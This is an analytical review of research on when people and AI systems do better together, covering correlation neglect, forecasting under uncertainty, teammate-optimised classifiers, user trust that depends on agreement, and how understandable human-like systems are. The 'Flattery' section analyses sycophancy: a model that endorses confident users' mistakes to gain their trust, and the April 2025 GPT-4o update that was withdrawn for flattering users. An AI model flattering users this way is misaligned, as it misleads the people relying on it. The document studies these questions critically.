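These two experiments are more encouraging than most. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone that follows a plan registered in advance and pools 370 measured effects from 106 experiments. On average, the person and AI system together did not do better than the better of the two alone, so complementarity was uncommon. Combinations did often outperform the person alone, which is augmentation.

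The average combines kinds of task with different results. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, who review these results in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, report that the pooled effect was significantly negative for prediction tasks, where the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. It was positive for creation tasks, such as producing text or artistic images with AI assistance. One possible reason is that a writer can keep one paragraph of a draft, rewrite another and see for herself whether the result is better, whereas someone predicting a patient's outcome usually gets one number and has to wait to find out whether it was right.

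The relative strength of the partners probably matters too. In their review of the literature, Hemmer and colleagues find that people generally improve when a high-performing model supports them, but that the pair nearly always does worse than the model alone. This matches the example with the stronger system. The person settles 60 per cent of the disagreements correctly, which is better than chance, but she ends up right on about 88 cases, while the system alone is right on 90.

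The meta-analysis covers studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so few of those experiments can have used a conversational language model, and none used the models of 2025 or 2026. The meta-analysis's findings therefore apply mainly to older systems that gave a person a prediction or recommendation to accept or reject. Newer systems are more capable, which raises the standard a person and an AI system together have to beat, but people can also question them and work through a problem with them over several exchanges.

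The design of the experiments may also have kept the results low. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed all 74 studies behind the meta-analysis and found that most gave participants little opportunity to learn, for example by not telling them afterwards whether a decision had been right. There was tentative evidence that complementarity was higher in the studies that gave this feedback, and explanations of the system's answers were associated with better results only in those studies. The studies also differed in other ways, so these comparisons can't show that feedback caused the improvement. But they fit the CAJA results, where players learnt Marvin's errors from the money they won and lost in each round.

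### Counting the same evidence twice

People often merge a system's estimate with their own instead of choosing between them. A doctor who puts a patient's risk at 30 per cent, and sees a program put it at 60 per cent, may settle on a figure in between. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when people overlook that both estimates rest partly on the same evidence.

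In their model, the world contains many small, independent clues about an unknown quantity. The person and the AI system each estimate the quantity by averaging the clues they have, and an estimate based on more clues is more precise. The overlap is the share of the system's clues that the person already has. The system's advice is entirely new to her when the overlap is zero and contains nothing new when it is one.

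An ideal reasoner would work out which part of the advice was new and adjust her estimate by that part alone, so the system could never harm her judgement. But experiments have found that people often treat related sources as if they were independent, an error known as correlation neglect. For example, suppose a doctor has already taken a blood test into account and the program has used the same test. If she makes this error, she will take the program's agreement as further confirmation and become too sure.

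Write p for the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, h for that of the person's evidence, a for that of the system's and r for the overlap. With T = p + h + a, the average squared error of a person who neglects the overlap is

1/T + 2ra/T²

The term 1/T is the error she would make if all the system's clues were new to her, and 2ra/T² is the penalty for overlap. The error is 1/(p + h) for the person alone and 1/(p + a) for the system alone. The table shows the results for three systems of increasing precision, with p = h = 1 and an overlap of 0.6. The last column is for an ideal reasoner.

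| Precision of the system (a) | Person alone | System alone | Person with system, counting twice | Person with system, ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.459 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

The weakest system makes the person perform slightly worse, because double counting hurts her more than the few new clues help. The middle system produces complementarity. The strongest system still helps her, but she would do better to let it decide, because her errors in combining the estimates outweigh the value of her own clues.

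Complementarity therefore exists only between two levels of precision. Below the augmentation threshold, (p + h)(2r − 1), the person does better alone, and above the automation threshold the system does. With the numbers in the table, these thresholds are 0.40 and 1.21. At an overlap of 0.7 they move to 0.80 and 1.06, and at 0.75 they meet and the range vanishes. In general, the range vanishes once the overlap reaches ½ + h/(2(p + h)). If the overlap is below one half, there is no lower threshold, because even a weak system then brings more new evidence than old.

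Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends mostly on the field of work and changes little as AI systems improve. A better system finds more clues in the same records, and the expert will already know roughly the same share of those clues. If so, each field moves up the scale of precision as AI improves, until automation is the better choice. They add that the overlap can change when a system gains access to new kinds of data or when people consider different evidence.

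The thresholds come entirely from the person's correlation neglect. An ideal reasoner always gains from the system and always adds to it, as long as each has evidence that the other lacks, though she may add little. With the strongest system in the table, ideal use lowers the error from 0.400 to 0.397, less than one per cent. Correcting correlation neglect would widen the range in which people are worth keeping in the decision, but their contribution would still be small where the system already has most of their evidence.

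When a person's evidence and an AI system's evidence don't overlap, the two together can be much more valuable than either alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If only one of them is available and flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5 per cent, perhaps too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient independently, it is 83.1 per cent. They advise developers to train systems on what people miss and to design interfaces that separate new information from what the user already has.

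### When nobody knows how good the advice is

The person in this model makes one mistake but otherwise knows a great deal, including exactly how accurate the system is. Users of a new language model seldom know its accuracy. A scientist can ask a language model to forecast the results of 1,000 experiments in an afternoon and compare its forecasts with her own, but she has to run the experiments to learn how often it is right. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when someone in her position can be sure of gaining from the advice.

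They look for a rule that uses the system's forecast and, on average, never does worse than ignoring it, for any level of accuracy she considers possible. If she knew the system's accuracy, almost any new information would help. When she doesn't know it, two conditions are enough. The system's forecasts must have at least some minimum positive relationship with the truth, and its errors must not be positively correlated with hers, so it must not tend to guess too high when she does.

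Under the rule, she starts with her own forecast, estimates what the system would usually forecast given hers, and compares that estimate with its actual forecast. She then moves her own forecast a small step in the direction of the difference. This can go wrong if she and the system share errors, because part of the system's forecast then follows her own mistakes, and she can't be sure whether the difference points towards the truth or away from it.

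A modest positive correlation is tolerable if

shared error < (minimum link between system and truth) × (share of her forecasts' variation that is noise)

Byun and Wilder measure the shared error and the link to the truth as covariances, which express how strongly two quantities vary together. If only a tenth of the variation in an expert's forecasts is noise, the shared error must be less than a tenth of the system's guaranteed link to the truth, while a poor forecaster can accept far more shared error. So when errors are positively correlated, mainly people with weak judgement can safely use the system, which Byun and Wilder see as a step towards automation. They guarantee that the person does better with the system than alone, which is augmentation but not necessarily complementarity.

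They then tested whether language models meet the condition, using GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which newer models have since overtaken. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions with 7,383 human forecasts, and 0.216 on forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. They tried several prompts to make the models err differently from people, such as asking them to correct likely human errors or to argue against the obvious answer. The correlation became negative in only one of twelve combinations of prompt and task, when the prompt to argue against the obvious answer lowered it to −0.338 on the survey experiments. In that case, combining the human and model forecasts gave an average squared error of 0.00490, compared with 0.00524 for the human forecasts alone after the best statistical adjustment.

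The ForecastBench figure probably overstates how much people and models think alike. Two forecasters who both say 70 per cent on a yes-or-no question will both be 30 points too low or both 70 points too high, even if they used entirely different evidence. The raw scores are also surprisingly poor, with an average squared error of 0.514 for the human forecasts and 0.451 for the model's, whereas answering 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25. The survey experiments are a better test because they ask for the size of an effect, and they showed a positive but modest correlation. Even so, the models' errors didn't become complementary by themselves, and prompting didn't reliably make them so.

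### A score that arrives after the decision

All these measurements of complementarity compare past decisions with the right answers. In *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán object that this comparison can't be made when someone has to decide. A doctor diagnosing a patient doesn't know the right answer, and if she did, she wouldn't need the system. Even if she and the system did better together on last year's patients, she can't tell from that whether to trust her own judgment or the system's output for this one. The result may also not hold for this year's patients if the developer has updated the system.

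They also object to what the score leaves out. It is relative, so two partners who are each right on 30 cases out of 100 are complementary if together they get 35 right. An average gain can hide a loss for one group of patients. The score also treats a tiny improvement that takes an hour of an expert's time the same as a large one that takes a minute.

To address this, they treat a record of complementarity as one sign that a person and a system working together under fixed rules are a reliable process. They rely on computational reliabilism, a theory of knowledge which holds that a person is justified in accepting a computed result if it comes from a process that usually gives adequate results. Other signs of reliability are that the data suit the question, that users know the system's typical failures, and that somebody monitors its results and tells users about updates.

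On this account, complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A system that makes no mistakes is reliable, even though no partner can improve on it. In another example from the same account, a forensic examiner compares voices with the help of a program that is accurate under tested conditions. The two nearly always agree, so working together gains little, and every extra check takes time and must withstand cross-examination in court. The laboratory is reliable mainly because of its strict procedures, and it has no reason to pursue complementarity for its own sake.

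To take account of such costs, Ferrario and colleagues subtract them from the gain:

net gain = (loss of the better partner − loss of the team) − (exchange rate × cost)

The exchange rate is the smallest improvement an institution will accept for each unit of effort. In the example with 100 cases, suppose the person spends five minutes on each of the 32 disagreements and settles three in four correctly. She gains 8 right answers for 160 minutes of work, or one for every 20 minutes. A cancer clinic might consider that gain worth the time, while a help desk would not.

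The repair is more useful to a patient or a regulator than to the doctor. Patients and regulators judge the process as a whole, so the repair gives them a reason to accept what the doctor and her system conclude together. The doctor has to settle the individual disagreements, and she can't tell from a good overall record which of the 32 to decide in her own favour. For that she needs something she can observe at the time, such as the type of case, her own confidence or a well-calibrated signal of the system's uncertainty.

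## Whether the two aims conflict

A person and an AI system can do better together than either would alone only if they sometimes disagree and the person knows when to defer to the system. Several researchers have argued that a designer can't fully provide both, because whatever makes a system worth consulting also makes its actions or accuracy harder to predict, or makes users less willing to follow it.

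### Predicting a better player

The argument about actions began as a problem in writing fiction. Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer, wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that all writers face this problem when they imagine an intelligence greater than their own. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a website about mathematics and AI alignment, applies the idea to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s:

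1. Deep Blue plays chess better than its programmers.
2. Suppose one of them could predict exactly which move it would make in any position.
3. She could then make those moves herself.
4. She would therefore play at least as well as Deep Blue, which contradicts the first step.

So the programmers must have given up the ability to foresee the program's moves when they made it better than themselves. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives the same argument as a proof about superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. The argument also seems to imply that predictability conflicts with complementarity, because a user who can foresee everything a system will do could do it all herself, and the system would add nothing.

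The reasoning is sound for exact moves, but Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. Somebody who has mastered noughts and crosses never loses, so no program can outplay her. The article also specifies that the person predicts "without machine aid". One reader objected in a comment that a person could predict every move by working through Deep Blue's calculations on paper, but conceded that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. The claim therefore has to be about what someone can predict in the time she has.

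A system can be predictable and still be useful because it saves time. Someone who asks a program to put 10,000 names in alphabetical order knows the rule it will follow and could do the job herself in a few days, but the program does it in a second. Most of the work Licklider wanted to hand to computers was of this kind.

The argument also rules out only perfect prediction. Yampolskiy accepts that people may predict a superior system's choices better than chance. A good amateur might guess most of a grandmaster's moves and still lose because of the few she missed. Likewise, a system could do what its user expects nearly all the time and be worth having for the few times it doesn't. Yampolskiy suggests, as a simple heuristic, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence, but his proof doesn't establish this.

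Predicting a move is also harder than recognising a good one. Engelbart's architect hadn't foreseen that a window would throw glare onto the road, but he understood the problem as soon as the computer showed it to him. Yampolskiy quotes another Arbital article on a more troubling possibility, strategies that people "wouldn't understand even if we caught a glimpse of them in advance". The Deep Blue argument shows only that the user couldn't have named all of a better system's actions beforehand, not that those actions must be impossible to understand.

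Finally, the argument leaves open whether people can foresee outcomes. Arbital describes a hypothetical second program called RandomBlue. On each turn, an observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both programs, yet she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she assumes it has found something she missed, whereas she assumes the same move from RandomBlue is a bad one picked by chance.

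Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, gives an example in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way she will turn at any junction, but he can predict that they will reach the airport, because he knows that is her goal and trusts her to get there.

The passenger needn't understand the route because the friend drives all the way. If the friend got out halfway and left the passenger to drive, the passenger's confidence about the destination would be much less justified. The club player is in that position when she takes over from Leela after one move. She needs to foresee how the game will go with her playing it, and the Deep Blue argument doesn't cover that.

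An AI system could be hard to predict because it searches among options that people rarely consider, yet still be less competent overall, according to another passage that Yampolskiy quotes. A designer therefore can't make a system more complementary just by making it less predictable.

### Giving up accuracy to help the team

A user who can't foresee a system's answers may still be able to foresee its errors. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021) argue that "predictable performance may be worth a slight sacrifice in AI accuracy". They study a user who sees a classifier's recommendation and confidence, then either accepts the recommendation or solves the case herself.

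A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses β points. Solving the case herself costs the user a further λ points of effort, and she gets it right with probability a. She takes the stated confidence, p, as the true chance that the recommendation is correct. Her expected payoffs are

accept: p − (1 − p)β

solve: a − (1 − a)β − λ

Accepting is at least as good when (1 + β)p ≥ (1 + β)a − λ. Dividing by 1 + β gives the lowest confidence at which she should accept:

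c = a − λ/(1 + β)

For a user who never makes a mistake on cases she solves herself (a = 1), with half a point of effort per case (λ = 0.5) and a penalty of one point for a wrong answer (β = 1), the threshold is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. She earns 0.5 points when she solves a case, and accepting a recommendation with 75 per cent confidence is also worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average, so she is indifferent between the two. If she were right only 80 per cent of the time, the threshold would fall to 0.55. If she were always right but the penalty were five points, it would rise to about 0.92.

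She ignores the classifier when its confidence is below the threshold, so its accuracy on those cases makes no difference. Suppose one classifier is 74 per cent confident on each of 100 cases, and is right that often. She solves them all herself and earns 50 points. Another classifier is right on 95 per cent of 40 cases and 55 per cent of the other 60, and its confidence matches these rates. It gets 71 cases right on average instead of 74, but she can accept its recommendations on the first 40. She earns 0.9 points on each of those and 0.5 on each of the rest, a total of 66.

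She would have got every case right by herself. Accepting the 40 recommendations saves her the time and effort of solving those cases, but she makes two mistakes on average.

Bansal and colleagues then trained classifiers to maximise the team's expected utility instead of the classifiers' own accuracy. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network on each of two artificial and four real datasets. Expected utility rose in ten of the twelve combinations, stayed the same in one and fell in one. But empirical utility, the payoff that the team's decisions would actually have earned, fell on all four real datasets with both classifiers. The table gives the results for the linear classifier before and after the change in training.

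| Task | Accuracy | Expected utility | Empirical utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (FICO) | 0.729 to 0.482 | 0.487 to 0.500 | 0.575 to 0.500 |
| Credit risk (German) | 0.754 to 0.739 | 0.529 to 0.529 | 0.594 to 0.575 |
| Reoffending | 0.669 to 0.499 | 0.485 to 0.500 | 0.520 to 0.500 |
| Death in hospital | 0.881 to 0.877 | 0.694 to 0.760 | 0.800 to 0.765 |

The two measures differ because expected utility depends on how much probability the classifier gave to the true answer. If the user accepts a correct recommendation made with 80 per cent confidence, expected utility rises by 0.6, but the team earns the full point.

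Bansal and colleagues report that the retrained classifier was always uncertain on the FICO data. The user therefore solved every case herself and earned 0.5, the same as with no classifier. Much the same seems, from the figures, to have happened on the reoffending data. In both cases the new training raised expected utility by removing the advice, even though the team had earned more than 0.5 in practice with the old advice.

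To check whether the mismatch arose only because training got stuck, they reduced each real dataset to two features and searched exhaustively for the best linear classifier. The mismatch remained. When they searched directly for the highest empirical utility, they found small gains on two of the real datasets (0.005 and 0.007) and small losses on the other two, which they attribute to overfitting. They have therefore shown on real data that the most accurate classifier need not be the best partner, but they haven't shown that a developer gains much by choosing another.

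Their figures also give some evidence against a conflict. With these payoffs, a classifier acting alone scores twice its accuracy, minus one, which is 0.762 for the original hospital classifier. The user alone scores 0.5, and the two together score 0.800. The team also scores higher than either alone on the other three real tasks. So by this measure, ordinary training for accuracy already produced complementarity, provided users are as rational as the model assumes. Bansal and colleagues did not test people, and they warn that it can be dangerous for users to trust every confident recommendation.

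In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) had 78 professional annotators draw boxes around faces in 30-second videos, a step used to blur faces for privacy. Some annotators worked without AI. Others started from boxes proposed by either a "restrained" system, which proposed only high-confidence boxes, or a "zealous" one, which also proposed many low-confidence ones. The scores below combine the share of boxes that are correct with the share of faces found.

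| | System alone | Person with system | Hours per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 94.5% | 1.05 |
| Restrained | 93.4% | 96.9% | 0.91 |
| Zealous | 90.9% | 96.8% | 0.73 |

The zealous system scored lower, but its team worked faster and reached about the same final quality. An annotator can delete a false box and its whole track through the video with two clicks, whereas adding a missing face may require adjusting a box in many frames. Both teams also outscored the person alone and the system alone. The annotators didn't have to foresee the zealous system's mistakes, since they could see when a box had no face in it. Xu and colleagues gave up accuracy for errors that were easier to correct, which is a different advantage from errors that users can predict.

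### When reliance depends on agreement

The users in Bansal's model follow good advice whenever the numbers favour it. Real users may stop listening to a system that has contradicted them. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, build a model around this possibility. (They are a different group from the Amin and colleagues who modelled double counting.) It has three premises:

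- When the user is confident, she keeps her own answer.
- When she is unsure, she follows the system with probability r, and otherwise keeps her own answer.
- The probability r equals the share of her confident cases in which the system agrees with her.

They call this agreement "alignment". The third premise draws on experiments by Lu and Yin, among others, who found that how much people trust a system depends heavily on whether it agrees with them when they feel sure. The premise is stronger than that finding because it assumes that reliance exactly equals agreement.

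If the system is right with probability s in the unsure cases and the user with probability u, her accuracy in those cases is

r × s + (1 − r) × u

Suppose a user is right half the time when unsure, and follows an adviser in those cases as often as it agrees with her when she is confident. The first adviser agrees with her in 95 per cent of confident cases and is right in 70 per cent of unsure ones, so her accuracy in unsure cases becomes 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.69. The second agrees with her in only 60 per cent of confident cases but is right in 80 per cent of unsure ones, so her accuracy becomes 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.68. The second adviser is more accurate in unsure cases but helps her slightly less, because she ignores it more often.

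Her improvement over working alone is r × (s − u), so agreement multiplies the system's accuracy advantage over her. If agreement falls by ten points, her accuracy falls by two points with the first adviser and three with the second. The larger the system's advantage in the cases where she is unsure, the more accuracy she loses when she stops following its advice.

Amin and colleagues then argue that a developer can't maximise both factors with a single model. To agree with a confident user, the model has to imitate her. To help her when she is unsure, it has to depart from her judgement. They express this as a theorem about a model with adjustable numbers θ. Write L_a(θ) for its disagreement with the user in confident cases and L_c(θ) for its error in unsure cases, both measured by a standard training loss. Suppose the developer makes a tiny change to θ in the direction that reduces disagreement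 fastest. Let T(θ) be the amount by which L_c rises for each unit that L_a falls. The theorem is

T(θ) ≥ (ρ/κ) × (d_c/d_a) × (−cos φ)

Here d_a is the model's distance from the model that agrees best with the user, and d_c is its distance from the model that does best in unsure cases. ρ measures how sharply the two losses curve relative to each other. φ is the angle between the directions in which each loss rises fastest, so −cos φ is 1 when the two aims are directly opposed. κ is 2α − 1, where α is the user's accuracy when confident. As the model gets closer to perfect imitation, each equal gain in agreement means a larger loss of performance in unsure cases. If the two aims stay opposed, that loss grows without limit.

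A model with one adjustable number, θ, illustrates this. Let disagreement be θ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and error in unsure cases be (θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. As θ falls from 1 to 0, error rises by (1 − θ)/θ per unit of disagreement removed. This rate is 1 at θ = 0.5, 9 at θ = 0.1 and 99 at θ = 0.01. But moving from 0.1 to 0 raises the error only from 0.81 to 1. The rate climbs so steeply because there is hardly any disagreement left to remove, and the same would happen near the minimum of almost any loss.

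The theorem also depends on the two aims being opposed. If the same change improves both, −cos φ is negative and the theorem implies no loss. It therefore describes how a conflict behaves where one exists, but does not prove that one must exist. The role of κ is less well supported than the rest. The proof first derives the result without κ, then adds it as an "optional" factor, using a lemma that assumes yes-or-no questions and independent errors by user and model.

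### One model or two

A given user is either confident or unsure in each case. If its inputs let it tell these cases apart, a sufficiently flexible model could repeat her answer whenever she is confident and give the true answer whenever she is unsure. The two losses would then have the same minimum. The theorem applies to models too limited to do this, such as one that must use a single straight boundary for all cases.

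Amin and colleagues illustrate the conflict with simulated college admissions. The correct decision depends on a weighted total of an applicant's test score and school grade average. The test score counts for three quarters of the total for privileged applicants and one quarter for underprivileged applicants, and the grade average makes up the rest. Applicants with a total of at least 0.5 should be admitted. An applicant with a test score of 0.9 and a grade average of 0.2 should therefore be admitted if privileged, with a total of 0.725, but rejected if underprivileged, with a total of 0.375.

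No model given only the two marks can get both applicants right, however flexible it is, but a model also given the group could. In the simulation, the two-model system uses the group to choose a model, while the single models receive only the marks, so some of the two-model system's advantage may come from the extra information. This problem would arise in practice if a user's confidence depended on something the system couldn't observe, such as a conversation with the applicant.

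Their remedy is to train one model to agree with the user in confident cases, using her answers as the correct ones, and another to be accurate in unsure cases. Ideally, the system would show the answer of the first model when she is confident and of the second when she isn't. But it usually can't observe her confidence, so Amin and colleagues compare the confidence of the models instead:

show the agreeing model's answer if C_a(x) ≥ C_c(x); otherwise show the other's

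C_a(x) and C_c(x) are the two models' confidence in their answers to case x. The team's accuracy is at most ε below that of ideal routing if two conditions hold. First, the agreeing model must be more confident than the other model whenever the user is confident. Second, when the user is unsure and the rule chooses the agreeing model by mistake, that model must be at most ε less likely to be right than the other.

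They tested the remedy on pictures of five everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and five breeds of dog, which they often confuse. Without help, the simulated person identified 65.1 per cent of the pictures correctly.

| How the developers trained the system | System alone | Person with system |
|---|---|---|
| For its own accuracy (standard) | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| For agreement in confident cases | 61.7% | 60.7% |
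| For accuracy in unsure cases | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| For the team's result | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models with the routing rule | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The two-model team did best, scoring six points higher than the standard one, but all the team decisions were simulated. Amin and colleagues used 4,644 human labels for 500 pictures to estimate which answers people give and how confident they are. They then applied their own reliance rule to decide when the simulated person followed the system. The experiment shows that the remedy works if people follow the rule, but it can't show whether they do.

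The systems also weren't equally accurate. To leave room for a human contribution, Amin and colleagues stopped training each model when it was about as accurate as a human. Together, the two models scored 82.6 per cent, far above the standard model's 69.9. Some or all of the team's extra six points may come from the system's higher accuracy rather than from keeping the user's trust. A single model with 82.6 per cent accuracy would have been a fairer comparison.

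The two-model team was also not complementary in the strict sense, because the system did better without the person. Under the first premise, she overrode it whenever she was confident, even when she was wrong and it was right. Two of the single models produced complementarity. The one trained for the team's result scored 65.0 per cent alone, the person 65.1 and the two together 70.9. This is a problem for the claim that one model is not enough, although the two-model team was more accurate overall.

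### Flattery

The reliance rule also makes endorsing a confident user's mistakes the system's best policy. The system gains trust by agreeing with her, whether or not she is right, and gains nothing by correcting her because she never listens. Researchers call this kind of behaviour sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate.

Suppose a user is confident in half of all cases and right in 80 per cent of those, and is right half the time when unsure. A perfectly accurate system contradicts her in 20 per cent of the confident cases. She keeps her own answer in those cases and trusts the system less, so she follows it in only 80 per cent of the unsure ones. She gets 80 per cent of the confident cases right and 90 per cent of the unsure ones, or 85 per cent overall. A second system repeats her answer whenever she is confident and is always right when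 she isn't. She trusts it completely and gets 90 per cent right overall, which is better than she did with the perfectly accurate system.

This result depends on the premise that a confident user never changes her mind, which Amin and colleagues did not test in their experiments. If she accepted more than half of the accurate system's corrections, she would do better with it than with the flatterer, even if she trusted it no more in unsure cases. If she were confident in 80 per cent of cases instead of half, accepting more than one correction in eight would be enough.

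Developers can encourage flattery without intending to. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of its release because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. This is a reason to be wary of agreement as a training target, though it doesn't confirm the reliance rule, because a user can like an answer without acting on it. The model that Amin and colleagues train for confident cases learns from the user's answers, including the mistakes, so the better it does its job, the more closely it reproduces them.

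### When the user is confident and wrong

Predictability and complementarity conflict mainly when the user is confident and wrong. If the system agrees with her, it leaves her mistake in place, but if it disagrees, it does what she least expects, and the correction looks to her just like a system error. When she is confident and right, an accurate system agrees with her. When she is unsure, she has no firm expectation for the system to violate, and she welcomes accurate advice.

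How she should respond depends on how reliable each of them is. Suppose she is right on 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases in which she feels confident, and a system with independent errors is right on 900. They disagree on 140. She is right in 95 of these and the system in 45, so if she can't tell which cases are which, she does best to keep her own answer. If the system were right on 990, they would disagree on only 59 cases and it would be right in about 50 of them, so she should accept its answer. In both situations, she needs to know how often the system is wrong, and preferably in which kinds of cases, but having predicted its answer doesn't help her.

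A designer can at least avoid needless disagreements by having the system withhold recommendations when users probably don't need them. *Designing AI That Keeps Human Decision-Makers in Mind* (McDowell, 2025) describes an experiment by Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess in which people made 25 simulated hiring decisions. One algorithm gave recommendations only where a person was likely to be unsure or wrong. People who used it made more accurate decisions than those who had a purely predictive algorithm or no algorithm. This is better evidence than a simulation of users, and it suggests that a system can be useful without flattering people. But such a system still has to correct confident users when they are probably mistaken, and they have to accept the correction.

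Whether a radiologist accepts a program's answer over her own may depend on what she can check. If she is sure that a scan is clear and the program marks a shadow she overlooked, she may change her mind at once. If the program instead relies on a pattern she can't see, she has only its track record to weigh against her own judgement. The program can then help her only if she accepts an answer that looks wrong given everything she can see.

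## Whether a system must think like a human to be understood

A radiologist who doubts a colleague's reading of a scan can ask for the reasons and usually follow them, because they have similar training and look for the same things. She may not be able to understand a program's reading if it relies on a pattern she can't see. A system that worked internally the way people do might therefore be easier to understand, but it might also make the same oversights as people.

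### The anthropomorphic dilemma

Some alignment researchers expect trouble with any AI system that can do almost every task at least as well as a competent person, whether or not it works internally much as people do. To count as human-like, a system has to share most of the mental processes that give people their general ability, few of which anyone can yet describe. It doesn't have to get angry, grow old or be slow at arithmetic.

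If a system does think like a human, developers can still improve its software in ways that nobody can improve a brain. They could let it hold many more ideas at once, or copy a useful habit of thought to ten thousand other systems. Ideas are worth more when they can combine with other ideas, so the system's ability might grow faster than the resources spent on it. The system could also learn from questions that take longer than a human lifetime to answer. It might then far surpass people soon after matching them.

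A person might understand each thought of an AI system that does not think like a human. On Engelbart's view, people can come to understand anything in small enough steps, but each step takes time. Nobody could read everything that ten thousand tireless colleagues wrote, even if they all thought like the reader and wrote in plain English.

If the system doesn't share these processes, the argument has four steps:

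1. People understand each other largely by finding a counterpart in their own minds. One person can guess what another will do with a coffee cup because a cup means much the same to both.
2. The effects of a goal or concept depend on the rest of the mind that holds it. In a system that works differently, a goal that looks familiar may lead to unfamiliar actions.
3. An observer who can't rely on the likeness has to rely mostly on the system's past behaviour.
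4. What she learns from behaviour tends to be shallow, and it fails when the system starts to use its abilities in a new kind of situation.

The Amidar agent is a small example of the last step, since its score collapsed when the researchers removed some enemies. Knowing how a system has behaved can still be useful, as it was to the CAJA players until an update changed where Marvin made errors.

People could also come to understand an unfamiliar system explicitly by studying how it works. Proponents of the dilemma accept this, but they expect it to be harder than explaining human thought, which is already hard.

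Proponents also allow exceptions where rules constrain behaviour regardless of what produces it, as in proof, law and negotiation. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author found it, and a supplier can rely on a contract without knowing how the customer's managers think. But a rule covers only what it specifies. Checking the proof establishes the theorem but doesn't help the mathematician predict what the author will do next. Proponents also doubt that anyone could write adequate rules for a system that keeps growing and that nobody understands.

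The argument is weakest where it divides systems into two kinds. Its proponents concede that likeness to humans varies by degree and along many dimensions. Language models, for example, learn from text that people wrote but process it with machinery quite unlike a brain. A model could resemble people in only some respects, and each resemblance would help a user predict only the behaviour that depends on it.

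### The case for human-like systems

People have a lifetime of practice at guessing what others think and will do. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* that users can apply this skill to a system that reasons and behaves like a human. Users should then find it easier to form an accurate mental model of the system and to make sense of what it does.

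Ying and colleagues distinguish human-like systems from human-level ones, which only match people's accuracy. A human-like system also makes similar mistakes, is unsure about similar questions, and varies in its answers as a population of people would. This definition concerns behaviour, and they point out that a system could meet it with entirely non-human internal workings. A user could predict such a system well in familiar cases, but according to the dilemma her predictions might fail in new ones. She couldn't tell from its answers alone whether it had reached them as a person would.

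Even likeness in behaviour is hard to establish. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) on topics such as irony, moral judgement and other people's beliefs. On average, people's answers matched the official ones only 69.7 per cent of the time. In a test of whether remarks were supportive, they matched 45 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A system with a perfect score on that test would answer quite differently from most people.

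Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems need shared concepts before they can share values. Young children often think that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. A child and an adult may both want to divide juice fairly and still disagree about how, because the child lacks the concept of volume.

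Shared words can hide such a difference. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that had learnt to apply the label "wolf" to snow in the background. Someone who assumed it recognised wolves might expect trouble with a blurred picture, but not that it would call a dog in the snow a wolf. People can talk about apples even if one imagines a red apple and another a green one, because they have similar experience of apples and can clear up misunderstandings as they talk. Rane and colleagues want communication with AI systems to work equally well.

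The Go program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players with the help of a move that he said no human would have made. Rane and colleagues make an exception for discovery, accepting that such unhuman behaviour may be "highly desirable" when people want innovation, while a self-driving car that makes mistakes no driver would make can be catastrophic. Ying and colleagues similarly consider human-likeness most important for subjective judgements, and think that copying human errors may do harm in theorem proving or predicting protein structures.

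### Whether people and models see the same similarities

Researchers can't inspect a concept directly, so they often compare people's judgements of similarity with a model's. They show people three pictures and ask whether the first is more like the second or the third. A model represents each picture as a list of numbers, and its choice is the picture whose list is closer to the first picture's. Representational alignment is how closely the two sets of judgements match. One simple measure is the share of comparisons on which people and the model make the same choice, so a model that matches people on 80 of 100 comparisons scores 0.8.

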